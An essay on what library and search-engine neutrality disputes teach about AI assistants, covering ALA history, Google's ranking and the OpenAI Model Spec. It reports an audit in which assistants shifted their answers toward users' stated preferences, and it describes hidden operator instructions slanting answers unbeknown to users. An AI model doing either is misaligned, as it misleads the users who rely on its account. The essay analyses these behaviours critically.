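# What library and search neutrality disputes can teach about AI assistants

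## How do a library, a search engine and an AI assistant each decide what a person sees?

Libraries, search engines and AI assistants cannot show a person everything, so somebody has to choose what to show. People may fairly ask whether that choice favours one side. Librarians have argued about this, under the name of neutrality, since the 1930s. Lawyers and regulators began a similar argument about search engines around 2000, and critics of Google later proposed "search neutrality", the idea that a search engine owes some form of even-handed treatment to the sites it ranks.

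AI assistants are the newest case. An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more text. It answers in words it generates, sometimes after a web search, while a library or a search engine mostly points to other people's work. The older disputes raise the separate questions of which arguments carry over to AI assistants and what changes when the system writes the answer itself.

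Both depend on where in each system somebody makes a choice, and on whether the user can see that choice. Take the question of whether rent control works. Rent control laws limit what landlords may charge or how fast they may raise rents. Supporters tend to judge rent control by whether tenants can stay in their homes, and critics by its effect on the supply and upkeep of rental housing, so two people can agree on every figure and still give different answers.

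### The library

A library first decides what to buy. *Responsibility for Selection*, guidance from the American Library Association (ALA), describes how libraries in the United States usually divide this work. A governing board is formally responsible for the collection but often delegates that responsibility. Professional staff make the final decisions, while readers, teachers and students can only recommend titles. The ALA wants every library to have a written selection policy, approved by its board and circulated widely. In *Acquisitions Procedures*, it also asks for an account of every step from first screening to final selection. Readers can therefore look up the rules, but individual decisions are harder to see because the shelves don't show which books the library never bought.

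A library that adopts the sample *Public Library Selection Policy* on Oklahoma's state website may not exclude a book for its author's background, its subject or its views. A reader who objects to a book can ask in writing for a reconsideration. The director and a professional committee then review the request and reply in writing, and the library's board may make the final decision. The policy's summary version bases these rules on intellectual freedom, librarians' term for the right to seek and receive information from all points of view without restriction. The grounds it lists for withdrawing a book are that it is outdated, damaged, rarely used or a duplicate. These grounds don't mention viewpoint, but they can affect which views stay on the shelves. If a town's readers mostly borrow books against rent control, the books in favour will be rarely used and become candidates for withdrawal.

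Next a cataloguer gives the book subject headings and a place on the shelf. In the Dewey Decimal system, housing as a social problem has the number 363.5 and the economics of land has 333, so a book on rent control may be shelved near books on homelessness or property markets. The reader can see the number on the spine but not the cataloguer's reasons for it. In its *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, ALA accepts software that drafts headings or suggests a classification, and leaves the final say with staff. It also asks libraries to keep predictable, non-personalised ways to find material, such as subject browsing and chronological lists, alongside any AI-enhanced search.

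Library staff also choose which books to display face-out near the door. Everyone can see the display, but probably few people ask who arranged it or why.

A librarian at the help desk who is asked "Does rent control work?" will often ask whether the person wants the law in their own city, the economic research, or material for a school debate. Librarians call this conversation the reference interview. The librarian still picks what to hand over, but does it in front of the reader, who can ask for something else.

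A person who looks up rent control in a library finds a shelf of books, or part of one. It might hold a history of tenants' movements, an economics text and a legal guide, each with an author's name on it. The library has not told them whether rent control works, so they have to read the books and decide what to do when the authors disagree.

### The search engine

Google has compared the web to an ever-growing library with billions of books and no central filing system. But librarians choose which books to buy, and no librarian approved the web's pages before they went up, so a search engine chooses among them afterwards.

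In its guide for website owners, Google divides search into three stages. In the first, crawling, automated programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. Google's algorithm determines which sites they visit, how often, and how many pages they fetch, and a site's owner can block them. In the second, indexing, Google's software analyses each page, groups pages with similar content and picks the most representative one from each group. It may leave a page out of the index, and low quality is a common reason. Searchers get no notice when a page drops out at either stage.

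Google ranks pages during the third stage, serving. Its systems search the index for matching pages and order them by quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors that can include the person's location, language and device. In Google's example, a search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and Hong Kong. Results for a search about rent control probably also vary by location, since the laws are local. Google says it doesn't accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher, and it treats advertising separately.

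A searcher sees the order of results but not the reasons for it. Sarah T. Roberts, who directs a centre for internet research at UCLA, said in Michigan Public's *Ask AI or just Google it?* (2026) that the workings of web search have long been "by design, inscrutable to end users". Google has since published more. In November 2026 it opened a public hub with information on its ranking systems, notices of changes and ways to send feedback, according to Schwartz's *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (2026). That should help people who run websites, but a searcher still can't learn from a general description of ranking why a landlords' association came out above a tenants' union in a particular search.

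Google also chooses how to lay out the results page, and it changed the layout a good deal in 2026. After the May redesign, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), a search can bring up an AI-written summary called an AI Overview, then a box for follow-up questions, along with the list of results. Google controls when the summary appears and has tried, for instance, to keep it off searches where the web has little good material. People who don't want the summary can pick the "Web" tab, which Računalniške novice, a Slovenian technology site, recommended to traditionalists because it still shows the classic results.

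Without the summary, the person who asked about rent control sees a list of results, which might include an encyclopedia entry, a newspaper feature, a city's official page and advocacy from both camps, each with its publisher's name. The search engine decides which result comes first, which matters a great deal to the sites, but other people wrote the pages. Carolina Milanesi, a technology analyst, told the US public radio network NPR, in a report that Michigan Public republished, that a set of results makes users feel in control of which answer they take. She expected AI search to weaken that feeling.

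### The AI assistant

A developer first trains a model on text, much of it from the web. Google tells site owners that its search models use publicly accessible, crawlable content "to learn patterns". Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better. The model contains no catalogue of the texts it learned from. The developer picks the training text, and users generally can't inspect it. Even the developer would struggle to list the books and articles behind a given sentence about rent control.

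In post-training, the next stage, developers shape how the model answers, and some publish guidelines describing the behavior they want. The *Model Spec* (2025) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes objectivity the default. On factual questions, the assistant should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally give context without taking a stance, except on fundamental human rights violations. Where a topic has several sides, it should present the strongest arguments for each and give each side attention according to how widely accepted and well supported it is.

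Rent control raises both a factual question, how it affects rents and building, and a moral one, whether keeping tenants in their homes would justify a loss of new flats. An assistant that treats the whole issue as factual may take a side, while one that treats it as moral will describe the positions without choosing between them. OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy follows the second approach, with a paragraph for, a paragraph against, and a closing line about balancing revenue, economic impact and fairness. Much of the answer therefore depends on how the model classifies the question, which the user doesn't see.

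OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that dozens of people have contributed text directly to the Model Spec and that anyone at the company can propose changes. Outsiders can send feedback, roughly as library patrons can recommend books. The company also concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document, and it has released a set of test scenarios to track the gap. Users can read the Model Spec much as patrons can read a library's policy, but they have no equivalent of the library's shelves to check it against.

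Some evidence suggests that political restraint in assistants comes from choices of this kind. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) included a control topic with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The researchers ran fifty conversations for each stated user preference and scored the answers on a scale where 5 is neutral. Every assistant shifted towards the user's taste, by between 1.72 points (Mistral) and 4.34 points (Grok) for each step in the user's preference, and almost no assistant refused to answer. The paper concludes that restraint on political topics is a choice and not a lack of capacity. The result does rule out incapacity, but it is weaker evidence that anyone chose the exact degree of restraint, since some of it could be a side effect of training for other purposes.

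A company that builds a product on someone else's model can also shape its answers, by giving the model standing instructions that the user never sees. OpenAI calls this company the developer, and others call it the operator. OpenAI ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with its own rules at the top, then the developer's, then the user's. Objectivity ranks low enough that a developer can override it. In one *Model Spec* example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the assistant complies. OpenAI acknowledges there that the user may not be aware of the change. The text of such instructions is private by default, and the assistant should not confirm or deny that confidential instructions exist. A landlords' association could therefore offer a housing-advice chatbot that argues against rent control, and a tenant might take its answer for the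 model's ordinary one. OpenAI's usage policies do forbid some forms of deliberate deception, and OpenAI has promised never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

The user's side of the conversation can also affect what an assistant says. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tested whether the material that builds up in a model's context changes its stated views, including those on rent control. OpenAI says it wants its models to depart from objectivity only when explicitly instructed to, and not to drift during a chat.

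Many assistants also search the web before answering, and search engines now have the same ability built in. Both count as AI search. The model often turns one question into several searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds leads to searches for the best herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. A question about rent control might lead to searches on both housing supply and evictions, or only on housing supply, and that choice would affect which side the answer favored. Choosing the searches is a form of selection, meaning the choice of what to hold, show or say when there isn't room for everything, and it happens before the person sees any sources.

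According to Google, as quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), the system then checks that the ranked results are relevant and passes snippets from them to the model. The model writes a response from what it has found, then cites and links to pages that support the response. Google says it also aims for a diverse set of sources. Still, a link chosen to support the text serves a different purpose from a link in a list of results. If the summary leaves out the case for rent control, the supporting links won't necessarily include it. *Google gives publishers more visibility in AI Mode* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google has begun to add a "Dive Deeper" section of related articles below the answers in AI Mode, its conversational search, which restores some of the old list.

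Finally, the model writes the answer. Every earlier choice influences the sentence about rent control, but no employee picks it. The person gets a paragraph, perhaps with a few links. In *When Search Starts Answering*, an opinion piece about library search tools, Kong grants that the old list of results was never perfectly neutral but argues that it left interpretation largely to the user. A smooth summary can hide what the system included, what it left out and how it ranked the material.

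### Five things that can be neutral

Neutrality means not favouring one side, but the word is of little use until someone says what the neutrality is about. People in these disputes have meant at least five things by it.

| Neutral about | The question to ask | How it could fail on rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Can everyone use the service on the same terms? | The library refuses cards to people without a fixed address, many of them renters. |
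| Selection | Does the choice of material favour a side? | The library buys only landlords' accounts. |
| Ranking | Does the order favour a side? | Critical pages fill the top of the list although supportive ones are just as good. |
| Wording | Do the words favour a side? | The answer describes rent control as "price-fixing". |
| Outcome | Does the service push opinion towards a side? | Readers come away more hostile to rent control than the evidence warrants. |

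A system can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Most readers will infer different verdicts from "rent control protects sitting tenants but may reduce new building" and "rent control may reduce new building but protects sitting tenants", although both contain the same two claims.

In selection, viewpoint diversity, the presence of several contested positions, is easy to confuse with equal room for each of them. When the evidence for the positions is very unequal, equal room produces false balance, and readers come away thinking that a question is more open than it is. Neutrality of outcome is even harder to apply, because a person who has only heard the case for rent control will probably change their view a little after reading a fair account of both sides. Taken strictly, this standard would rule out telling that person anything new, so anyone who uses it has to say which changes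 of mind count as a fault.

These tests apply to different parts of the three systems. A library writes little beyond catalogue records and labels, so neutrality of wording comes up mainly in its subject headings. A traditional search engine is tested mainly on its ranking. An assistant selects, orders and words its material in the same few sentences, and a tenant who finds the paragraph slanted can't easily tell whether the cause was the training text, a hidden instruction, a search that never ran or a badly placed "but". Librarians were the first to argue about neutrality, and they argued mostly about access and selection.

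## What have librarians meant by neutrality?

American librarians did not start out neutral. *Clarifying Intellectual Freedom, Neutrality, and Professional Expertise to Better Defend Libraries* (Jaeger and Jennings-Roche, 2025) reports that most of the librarians who founded the ALA in 1876 thought the reading public could not choose its own books well and saw it as their job to supply the correct ones. The ALA and the state associations issued lists of the exact titles a library should stock, depending on the size of the town. Many libraries refused to carry the immensely popular Oliver Optic novels because librarians thought the books gave poor readers too much hope of a better life. As late as 1928, Charles Compton of the St. Louis Public Library thought the public would be intelligent enough to pick its own reading only in the "far distant future."

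By 1935 Compton was president of the ALA and sounded quite different. He told library trustees that American public libraries generally offered the best material on all sides of every question, and he called that freedom their most precious asset. Campbell (2014), in *Reexamining the Origins of the Adoption*, traced the change through ten years of the ALA's bulletin and found several causes, including the suppression of opinion in Germany and Italy and a tariff law that let customs officials keep out foreign books. The change was uneven. In 1933 the ALA's executive board considered a request to respond to the Nazi book burnings and decided to do nothing.

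### The Library Bill of Rights

The American Library Association's *Literary Landmark* entry for Des Moines, Iowa, dates the first library bill of rights to November 21, 1938, when the public library's board adopted a text by its director, Forrest Spaulding. According to LaRue's *Are libraries neutral?*, local people had protested against Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, and Spaulding thought Americans might need to know what was going on in the world. On June 19, 1939, the ALA's council adopted three of Spaulding's four clauses almost word for word.

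The first two clauses dealt with selection and called for collections that represented all sides of a question. The third opened library meeting rooms to all community groups on equal terms, whatever their beliefs. The document therefore covered neutrality in both selection and access, and librarians have shifted between the two meanings ever since.

The ALA's handbook on intellectual freedom presented the bill as a response to bans on John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*. Campbell shows that the dates don't fit, because the novel came out in March 1939 and most of the organized bans and burnings came after the June vote. The preamble instead cited growing intolerance in many parts of the world and its effect on minorities.

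Heckart's *The Library as a Marketplace of Ideas* traces librarians' case for holding material on all sides to the theory in its title, familiar from law and political science, that ideas should compete freely and the public should judge among them. But the ALA did not yet trust the public completely. In its national plan of December 1938, it told librarians not to become propagandists and rejected all censorship, with a large exception for "the community's own standards of good taste".

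The case against neutrality is just as old. In "The Myth of Library Impartiality" (1938), Bernard Berelson argued that librarians should stop claiming to be impartial and work openly for democracy. Archibald MacLeish, then head of the Library of Congress, argued in 1940 that opening a library is already a political act because it gives people information they would not otherwise have.

### Asheim on selection and censorship

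A librarian who promises to represent all sides still has to reject most books. In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), the library scholar Lester Asheim asks how that differs from censorship. He imagines a reader who can't get James Joyce's *Ulysses* because customs officers stopped it at the border, a local pressure group forced it off the shelves, or the librarian decided not to buy it. Most people would call the first two censorship, but the reader goes without the book in all three cases.

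One defence against the charge of censorship is that librarians control only their own building. Asheim rejected it because in many towns the library was the only real source of books. Judging censorship by how far a librarian's decision reaches also gives the wrong verdicts. A small-town library that passed up an expensive scholarly book would be censoring, but a big-city library that rejected a book of minority political opinion would not.

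A shortage of money and space is a better excuse but an incomplete one, since librarians apply standards that would lead them to refuse some books even if money were no problem. Asheim examined four of these standards (the author's sincerity, the quality of the writing, the book's effect on readers, and the custom of the community) and found that a censor could use every one. Readers tend to find an author sincere when they agree with the author, and a book well written when they like its ideas. Nobody had good evidence about how books affect readers, and a library that followed community custom would have kept out most of the classics.

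He concluded that the difference lies in how people apply the standards.

| | Selector | Censor |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Reasons to keep the book | Reasons to reject it |
| Judges | The work as a whole | Single words and passages |
| Considers | What is in the book | The author's politics, race, religion or private life |
| Has in mind | A rational adult reader | The weakest or most easily corrupted reader |
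| Starts from | A presumption of free thought | A presumption of control |

By these tests, a librarian who rejects a good book to avoid controversy is also a censor. Asheim had some sympathy for such librarians, since he also liked "three square meals a day", but he didn't accept job security as a literary criterion.

These tests depend on a librarian's reasons, which are hard to observe. Asheim knew that people flatter themselves, and wanted their claims checked against their actions. That probably works better for many decisions than for one. A single refusal could have any motive, but if a librarian looks for flaws in books against rent control and merits in books in favour of it, the collection will show a pattern of favouring rent control.

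Asheim's tests also guide purchases less than they seem to. Nearly every book has something good in it, so a librarian with money for ten books and forty decent candidates still has to choose. The librarian can use the tests to rule out bad reasons for rejecting a book, but not to decide which thirty to reject.

### Should the librarian have opinions?

In Britain, D. J. Foskett shifted the question from the books to the librarian. In his 1962 lecture, *The Creed of a Librarian: No Politics, No Religion, No Morals*, he wrote that a librarian at work "ought virtually to vanish as an individual person". He meant something closer to loyalty than indifference, since he thought librarians should set aside their own politics and enter into the reader's.

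Younger American librarians soon demanded the opposite. Samek (1996), in *The Library Bill of Rights in the 1960s*, describes how students and new librarians at the ALA's 1968 conference in Kansas City pressed the ALA to show some responsibility on matters outside libraries. They won a Social Responsibilities Round Table, a formal group within the association. A year later, they and their allies wanted the profession to take positions on race, war and inequality.

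The ALA had meanwhile changed its bill of rights. Until 1967, the ban on removing books for partisan reasons protected only reading matter of "sound, factual authority". The ALA dropped the phrase after a Catholic librarian in Belleville, Illinois, excluded a Protestant document on the ground that it lacked such authority. Samek quotes Baldwin, a legal critic of the bill, who wondered whether a standard of factual correctness might have some value. It surely does, but the Belleville case shows how easily a person can use it against a rival belief.

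In 1972 David Berninghausen, who directed the library school at the University of Minnesota, attacked the new movement in *Library Journal*. He argued that librarians should select from everything published, whatever their own convictions, and that the ALA should stay out of issues unrelated to libraries. He thought that if the association took sides on such issues, it would end up deciding which books libraries could hold.

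The replies were angry. E. J. Josey, a Black librarian from the South, wrote that he had experienced Berninghausen's kind of intellectual freedom and rejected it as hostile to his own. Patricia Schuman asked where Berninghausen had been when libraries were not buying the publications of protest movements. Her question exposed a weakness in his argument, because the round table had put together *Alternatives in Print*, a guide to small and radical publishers, after ordinary libraries ignored them. The round table's members said they wanted to add the underground press to the shelves without removing anything.

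On collections, the critics wanted more of what Berninghausen said he wanted. They objected that libraries claiming to be neutral in selection bought mostly from large, respectable publishers. The real disagreement was over whether the ALA itself should speak on public questions, and the two sides never settled it on the merits. Samek thinks fear of losing the ALA's tax exemption ended the discussion. The ALA's limits on speaking out have also shifted. Jaeger and Jennings-Roche point out that its policy manual contains many political positions, including a resolution against nuclear weapons.

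### The 2018 debate

At the ALA's 2018 midwinter meeting in Denver, the association's president, Jim Neal, put the question of library neutrality to eight speakers: two in favour, two against and four to respond. *Are Libraries Neutral?* (2018), published in the association's magazine, *American Libraries*, contains edited versions of their remarks.

James LaRue, who headed the ALA's Office for Intellectual Freedom, spoke first. He defined neutrality narrowly, as not denying people services or trying to silence them because of who they are or what they believe. He applied this to service, rooms and collections, but the cases he described show that he was much stricter about service and rooms than about collections.

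LaRue would not let library staff judge users' beliefs, but he did let expert opinion influence what libraries collect. When a librarian asked him whether to give out contact information for a hate group, he said yes. A library director asked whether a local group could use a meeting room to show a film claiming that vaccines cause autism. LaRue checked the library's policies and said yes, adding that the library was free to invite medical experts and put articles in the room. But when Holocaust deniers complained to him that Amazon had stopped selling some of their books, he did not think libraries had to buy them, unless a library collects historical works. Collections change with local demand, what librarians know about new books and the consensus in each field, so people who think the earth is flat won't find much to support them.

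Em Claire Knowles, the other speaker in favour, thought librarians have to work at neutrality. She wanted a written selection policy, drafted by staff who hold different opinions and feel free to disagree at work. She also called neutrality the first rung on the ladder to social justice, which put her closer to the other side than to LaRue.

Chris Bourg, director of libraries at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined neutrality as the dictionary does, as not helping either side. She argued that a town has already taken a side when it spends public money on shared books, and that a library has too when it chooses to include views many residents find repellent. R. David Lankes, who directed a library school in South Carolina, said that good librarians don't treat everyone equally, because a poor child needs a different level of service from a college-educated adult.

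Most of the four who responded agreed with Bourg and Lankes. Emily Drabinski pointed out that a library that buys 45 copies of *Fire and Fury*, a bestseller about the Trump White House, can't spend the same money on poetry from Cave Canem. Kelvin Watson thought neutrality let librarians avoid responsibility, though he also opposed any suppression of ideas. Emily Knox argued that a library that declines to support Black Lives Matter has still made a decision, and that the supposedly neutral choice nearly always favours the status quo.

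Kathleen de la Peña McCook described a workman at her house who saw her political signs and warned her that he was "a deplorable", Hillary Clinton's word for some of Donald Trump's supporters. He didn't think the public library was meant for people like him. McCook said libraries can't show people both sides if those people don't come in.

### Keep or remove

Bourg's best evidence came from the 2016 General Social Survey of American adults, in which 51% said they would favour removing a book by an anti-American Muslim clergyman from their public library. The figure was 35% for a book arguing that Black people are inferior, 25% for books by communists, and 17% for books by an openly gay man. A library has to either keep such a book or not, and if it keeps the book, it sides with the people who want it kept.

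Suppose the library looks for a neutral rule. If it follows the majority, it removes the clergyman's book by a narrow margin and keeps the racist one, because fewer people object to it. If it removes any book that anyone objects to, it removes all four. If it keeps every book its staff have properly selected, it keeps all four and overrules half the public on the clergyman's book. Every rule lets one side win, so Bourg is right about the dispute over removal.

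But the third rule does treat the four authors alike, protecting the gay author on the same terms as the racist. LaRue, replying to readers of his speech, said that his office mostly used such rules to defend books and displays about gay and transgender people, and that this meant also protecting the occasional distasteful group.

*The concept of neutrality* (Macdonald and Birdi, 2020) recounts the same argument among philosophers about the liberal state. Critics say that a state that stays neutral between ways of life inevitably favours some of them, because individualists do better under it than close-knit communities. One reply, associated with John Rawls, is that the state need only be neutral in how it justifies its laws. It must not defend a law by ranking one way of life above another, even if the law's effects are uneven. A library can meet a similar standard, even though whatever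 it does about a disputed book will favour one side.

### Were the speakers answering the same question?

Rick Anderson, a university librarian, thought much of the disagreement in Denver came from how Neal had phrased the question. In *Libraries and the Contested Terrain of "Neutrality"*, published in The Scholarly Kitchen, he argued that nobody can say whether libraries are neutral without asking "neutral about what?" In his reading, LaRue answered a question about discrimination between users, Bourg answered a question about the library's history and commitments, and Knowles answered one about bias as something to strive against.

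The speeches support much of Anderson's view. LaRue said that librarians have values and that libraries campaign for literacy, so he could accept Bourg's point about public money without changing his position. He objected only to unequal treatment because of belief, and Lankes's poor child gets extra help because of need. Drabinski's budget example disproves only the claim that a library could buy everything, which LaRue never made. In *LIS neutrality*, Macdonald (2022) draws on Wittgenstein to reach a similar view, that "neutrality" covers several related ideas and that a library might apply it in some areas and not in others.

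Asking "neutral about what?" doesn't resolve all of the disagreement, though. LaRue would let white supremacists book a room on the same terms as anyone else. Drabinski replied that people who aren't targets of such a group don't have to know how dangerous it is. Both would say they mean neutrality about access to the room.

Anderson saw this difficulty in his own solution too. He first suggested that libraries take a stand on broad values, such as opposing racism, and stay neutral on narrower questions. Then he noticed that people who all oppose racism may disagree about whether a given book or group is racist. With books, a library can leave such disagreements open. It can hold works for and against corporal punishment without being neutral about child abuse, because it hasn't said whether all such punishment is abuse. This is harder with meetings, because other users are in the building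 at the same time.

### The meeting-room dispute

At its annual conference in New Orleans that same summer, the ALA's council adopted a new interpretation of the Library Bill of Rights on meeting rooms. Under it, a public library that lets charities and sports clubs use its rooms cannot exclude religious groups, political parties or "hate groups". School Library Journal's *Free Speech Debate Erupts with ALA's Inclusion of Hate Groups* reported that the words "hate groups" had not been in the draft. LaRue explained that somebody had asked whether a library must let the Ku Klux Klan meet there, and that his office preferred to answer directly.

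Many librarians were appalled, and some organized under the hashtag #NoHateALA. Tyler Vachon wrote that libraries are buildings with real people in them, and that those who see a branch give space to a hate group will conclude they are no longer safe there. LaRue replied that the term "hate group" can be stretched, and that people had already applied it to Black Lives Matter and to book discussion groups. Martin Garnar, who co-chaired an ALA working group on diversity, thought libraries could follow the law on room use and also put more effort into serving the people such groups target.

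LaRue and Vachon were both talking about access. LaRue meant permission to use the room, and Vachon meant whether people would actually come. A rule that admits everyone may in practice drive some people away. McCook had the same worry about her workman, from the other end of politics. Neither side offered figures on how many people stay away. The council rescinded the new text that August but couldn't change the law behind it, because the duty to treat speakers alike came from the First Amendment, not the ALA.

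### What librarians say when researchers ask them

The people who make speeches about neutrality may not be typical. Scott and Saunders (2021), in *Neutrality in public libraries*, surveyed how the profession defines the word, which was also Anderson's question. Macdonald and Birdi instead held long interviews with seven librarians from academic, public and workplace libraries, including at least one newcomer and one veteran from each sector. They asked when neutrality comes up, whether anyone can be completely neutral, how it ranks against other values and whether it affects daily work.

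They sorted the answers into four conceptions. Librarians might treat neutrality as a core value, as subservient to other values, as a cover for hidden values, or with ambivalence. The published literature also yielded four conceptions, one favourable and three critical. People who write articles about neutrality mostly take a side, and none of these four conceptions matched the ambivalence that working librarians sometimes express.

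In *A librarian, a priest, and a prison warden walk into a bar*, Hartman-Caverly counts five of the seven people as opposed to neutrality because they wanted library work to serve progressive causes. Seven people are too few to show much about how common that view is, and the method is meant to map the range of views, including conflicting views within one person, rather than measure how many people hold each one.

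*Survey Confirms Strong Support for Intellectual Freedom in Public Collection Development Librarians* (Costello, 2019) reviews Oltmann's survey of public libraries in nine Midwestern states. Oltmann contacted 3,018 libraries and got 645 replies, about 21%, from the staff member mainly responsible for choosing books. Of these respondents, 94.9% agreed that they uphold intellectual freedom and resist all censorship, and only one disagreed that everyone has the right to information from all points of view. Yet 39.8% said that the ALA's position sometimes conflicted with their personal beliefs.

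The near-unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks, because Oltmann took the statements from the ALA's own documents and few librarians would reject them on a form. A survey Busha published in 1972 had found librarians more willing to endorse the principle than to apply it under pressure. The 39.8% is more useful because it indicates that many librarians support the rule even though their own views differ from it, which is roughly what Foskett asked of them. But a survey can't show whether they follow the rule or their own views when they order books.

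### Where the profession stands in 2026

The American Library Association (ALA) turned 150 in 2026 without an agreed meaning for "neutrality". In its *Library Bill of Rights* (1939, last amended in January 2019), the ALA still tells libraries to present all points of view on current and historical issues. Yet when Anderson republished his essay in 2024, he noted that the ALA was also condemning "neutrality rhetoric" for encouraging white supremacy and fascism, and he called its message incoherent.

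Jaeger and Jennings-Roche want to drop neutrality because they think it has left libraries defenceless. For decades librarians told the public that they supply information and do not judge it. Now campaigners want books removed, and they can ask why a librarian's judgement should count for more than theirs. It's a fair point about tactics. The remedy, though, is to bring back some of the expert authority that librarians claimed in 1876, and its supporters would need a way to keep a future Belleville librarian from abusing it. (Both writers admit that the early version was condescending.)

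Other librarians want neutrality back. In the U.S. Department of Education's *Reviving Library Neutrality in an Age of Activism*, Caleb May describes the Association of Library Professionals, a rival to the ALA that grew out of meetings in 2023 and has members in 39 states. He accuses the ALA of activism and wants librarians to offer books impartially, but also to choose and place them according to the local community's standards and sensibilities. Those aims conflict when the community dislikes a view. Asheim had already listed community custom among the standards useful to a censor.

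Hartman-Caverly defends neutrality on different grounds, as a refusal to interfere. In this view, librarians may build a varied collection and display it well, but they should not try to improve readers' beliefs, even in a good cause, because people have a right to form their opinions without being watched or directed. Macdonald (2023) tries to reconcile the camps by treating intellectual freedom and social responsibility as complementary values. A Montana State Library training handout from February 2026 presents neutrality as essential to democracy "OR" as a myth, and ends by inviting discussion.

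### What this means for an AI assistant

Hardly anyone in this dispute has argued that a library should serve people worse because of their opinions. In *Library Neutrality is a Myth*, Knox (2018) quotes another librarian, Jenna Freedman, as saying that a person can be non-judgmental without being neutral. LaRue was mostly asking librarians to be non-judgmental towards users. The criticisms of neutrality don't undermine this part of it, which applies fairly directly to AI assistants. A landlord and a tenant who ask about rent control should get equally careful and complete help, and so should a socialist and a libertarian.

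Equal access may even suit assistants better than libraries. The most serious objection to it was that library users share a building. Users of an assistant don't, so one person's conversation doesn't make another feel unsafe. Someone can still use an answer to hurt others, but that is a reason to look at the request rather than the user's politics.

Foskett's creed does not transfer well to AI assistants. A librarian who takes on the reader's politics to help them still hands over books by other people, which are the same for every borrower, but an assistant that did this could rewrite the evidence to suit each user. The audit of political alignment found that assistants do adapt in this way on the harmless question of pineapple on pizza. If they did the same with the research on rent control, a landlord and a tenant would get different accounts of it.

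Neutrality of content raises the same problem as Bourg's four books. If somebody asks an assistant for the best case for an unpopular position, it either writes the case or declines. The developer who sets the policy takes a side either way, and refusing is no more neutral than leaving a space on a shelf empty.

Pinnell-Stevens's *Lester Asheim in Cyberspace* applied Asheim's distinction between selection and censorship to the internet, and it can be applied to AI assistants too. A developer has less excuse than a librarian for leaving something out, because one more answer takes up no shelf space and costs very little. If an assistant won't discuss a subject, shortage can't explain it, so it makes sense to ask what standard the developer applied and how, and whether the developer looked first for what was worth keeping in an answer or for what might cause trouble. A filter that blocks any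 reply containing a certain word fails Asheim's test because it doesn't judge the reply as a whole. A rule made to avoid bad headlines also fails, because it isn't based on the value of the answer.

Asheim could put such questions to the person who had rejected the book. When a model declines a request, nobody has considered that particular request, so the questions have to go to the people who wrote the guidelines and chose the training examples. Published guidelines help, but outsiders can't tell a selector from a censor unless the guidelines include the reasons for the rules.

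Developers also can't follow the ALA in dropping factual authority as a condition. A library can hold an inaccurate book because the author's name is on the cover and the library hasn't vouched for it. An assistant's account of rent control has no other author, so its developer needs some standard of accuracy and has to be able to show that it isn't the one used in Belleville.

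## What does the reference desk teach about answering questions?

The rules librarians made for the reference desk are a closer precedent for AI assistants than the rules they made for buying books. A library shelf offers everybody the same books, but a reference librarian listens to one person, works out what that person needs and replies in words. An AI assistant does the same sort of job.

People who ask an assistant questions are also in a similar position to library users. Bunge points out in *Ethics and the Reference Librarian* that a user usually knows much less than the librarian about finding information and has more to lose if the search goes badly. Unlike someone who can compare the books on a shelf, a person who asks a question has to trust whoever answers it. Most people who ask an assistant about rent control can't check the answer without doing the research they hoped to avoid.

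### The reference interview

People rarely begin with the question they want answered. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* describes four levels of need behind a request. A visceral need is a vague sense that something is missing. It becomes a conscious need when the person can describe it, even if they ramble, and a formalized need when they can state it clearly. The librarian hears the compromised need, which is the question as the person has adapted it to what they think a library can supply. For example, "Does rent control work?" may well be the compromised form of a question about a letter someone got from their landlord that morning.

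In the reference interview, the librarian starts from the question and finds out five things: the subject, the person's motive, something about the person, how the question fits the way the library organizes its material, and what kind of answer the person expects. For a question about rent control, the motive probably matters most, since the tenant with the letter, a student and a city councillor all need different material. None of them asked for the librarian's opinion of the policy, and after a good interview the librarian seldom has to give one.

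An assistant that replies at once has to guess which of these people is asking. If it guesses wrong, it may give the tenant a general judgment on rent control, which is the least useful answer and the one most likely to take a side. Asking one question about the city or the purpose would often prevent this. But it would also annoy people who wanted a quick answer, so asking makes more sense when the possible answers differ a lot.

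Copying the interview too faithfully is risky because an assistant that learns about the user may adapt its conclusions to them, as in the pineapple test. The assistant needs to know what the user wants the answer for, but rarely how they vote.

### Who decides what

Bunge has a different worry, that some librarians justify the interview by saying users don't really know what they need, which can turn into deciding for them. Drawing on Michael Bayles's work on professional ethics, Bunge compares ways to divide the decisions, including paternalism, where the professional decides for the client's own good, and a contract, where the two bargain as equals. He rejects paternalism because users understand their own situation and can tell when they have found what they wanted, and he thinks a contract assumes more equality than usually exists.

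Bunge prefers a fiduciary relationship, a legal term for one in which the weaker party has to trust the stronger, who takes on special duties in return. The librarian makes the judgments about sources and how to use them, while the user decides on values, goals and what to do with the information. OpenAI draws a similar line between factual and moral questions, but Bunge gives a reason for it. An AI developer may well know more than a tenant about how to weigh housing studies, but it has no expertise in how much the tenant should care about new construction.

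The same duty of trust supports the profession's rule on personal opinions. The ALA's code of ethics requires librarians to distinguish between their personal convictions and professional duties, and to keep their beliefs from interfering with access to information. *Public Libraries, City Planning, and Pluralism* (Dudley, 2025) compares this with the Canadian code, which has a similar rule and calls it neutrality, a word the ALA's code doesn't use.

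Bunge applies the rule strictly. A librarian with a religious objection to birth control must still properly help a user who asks about it. He accepts that librarians have opinions, but he thinks those who know their own opinions well are better at keeping them out of their work. He thinks a written policy on reference service also helps.

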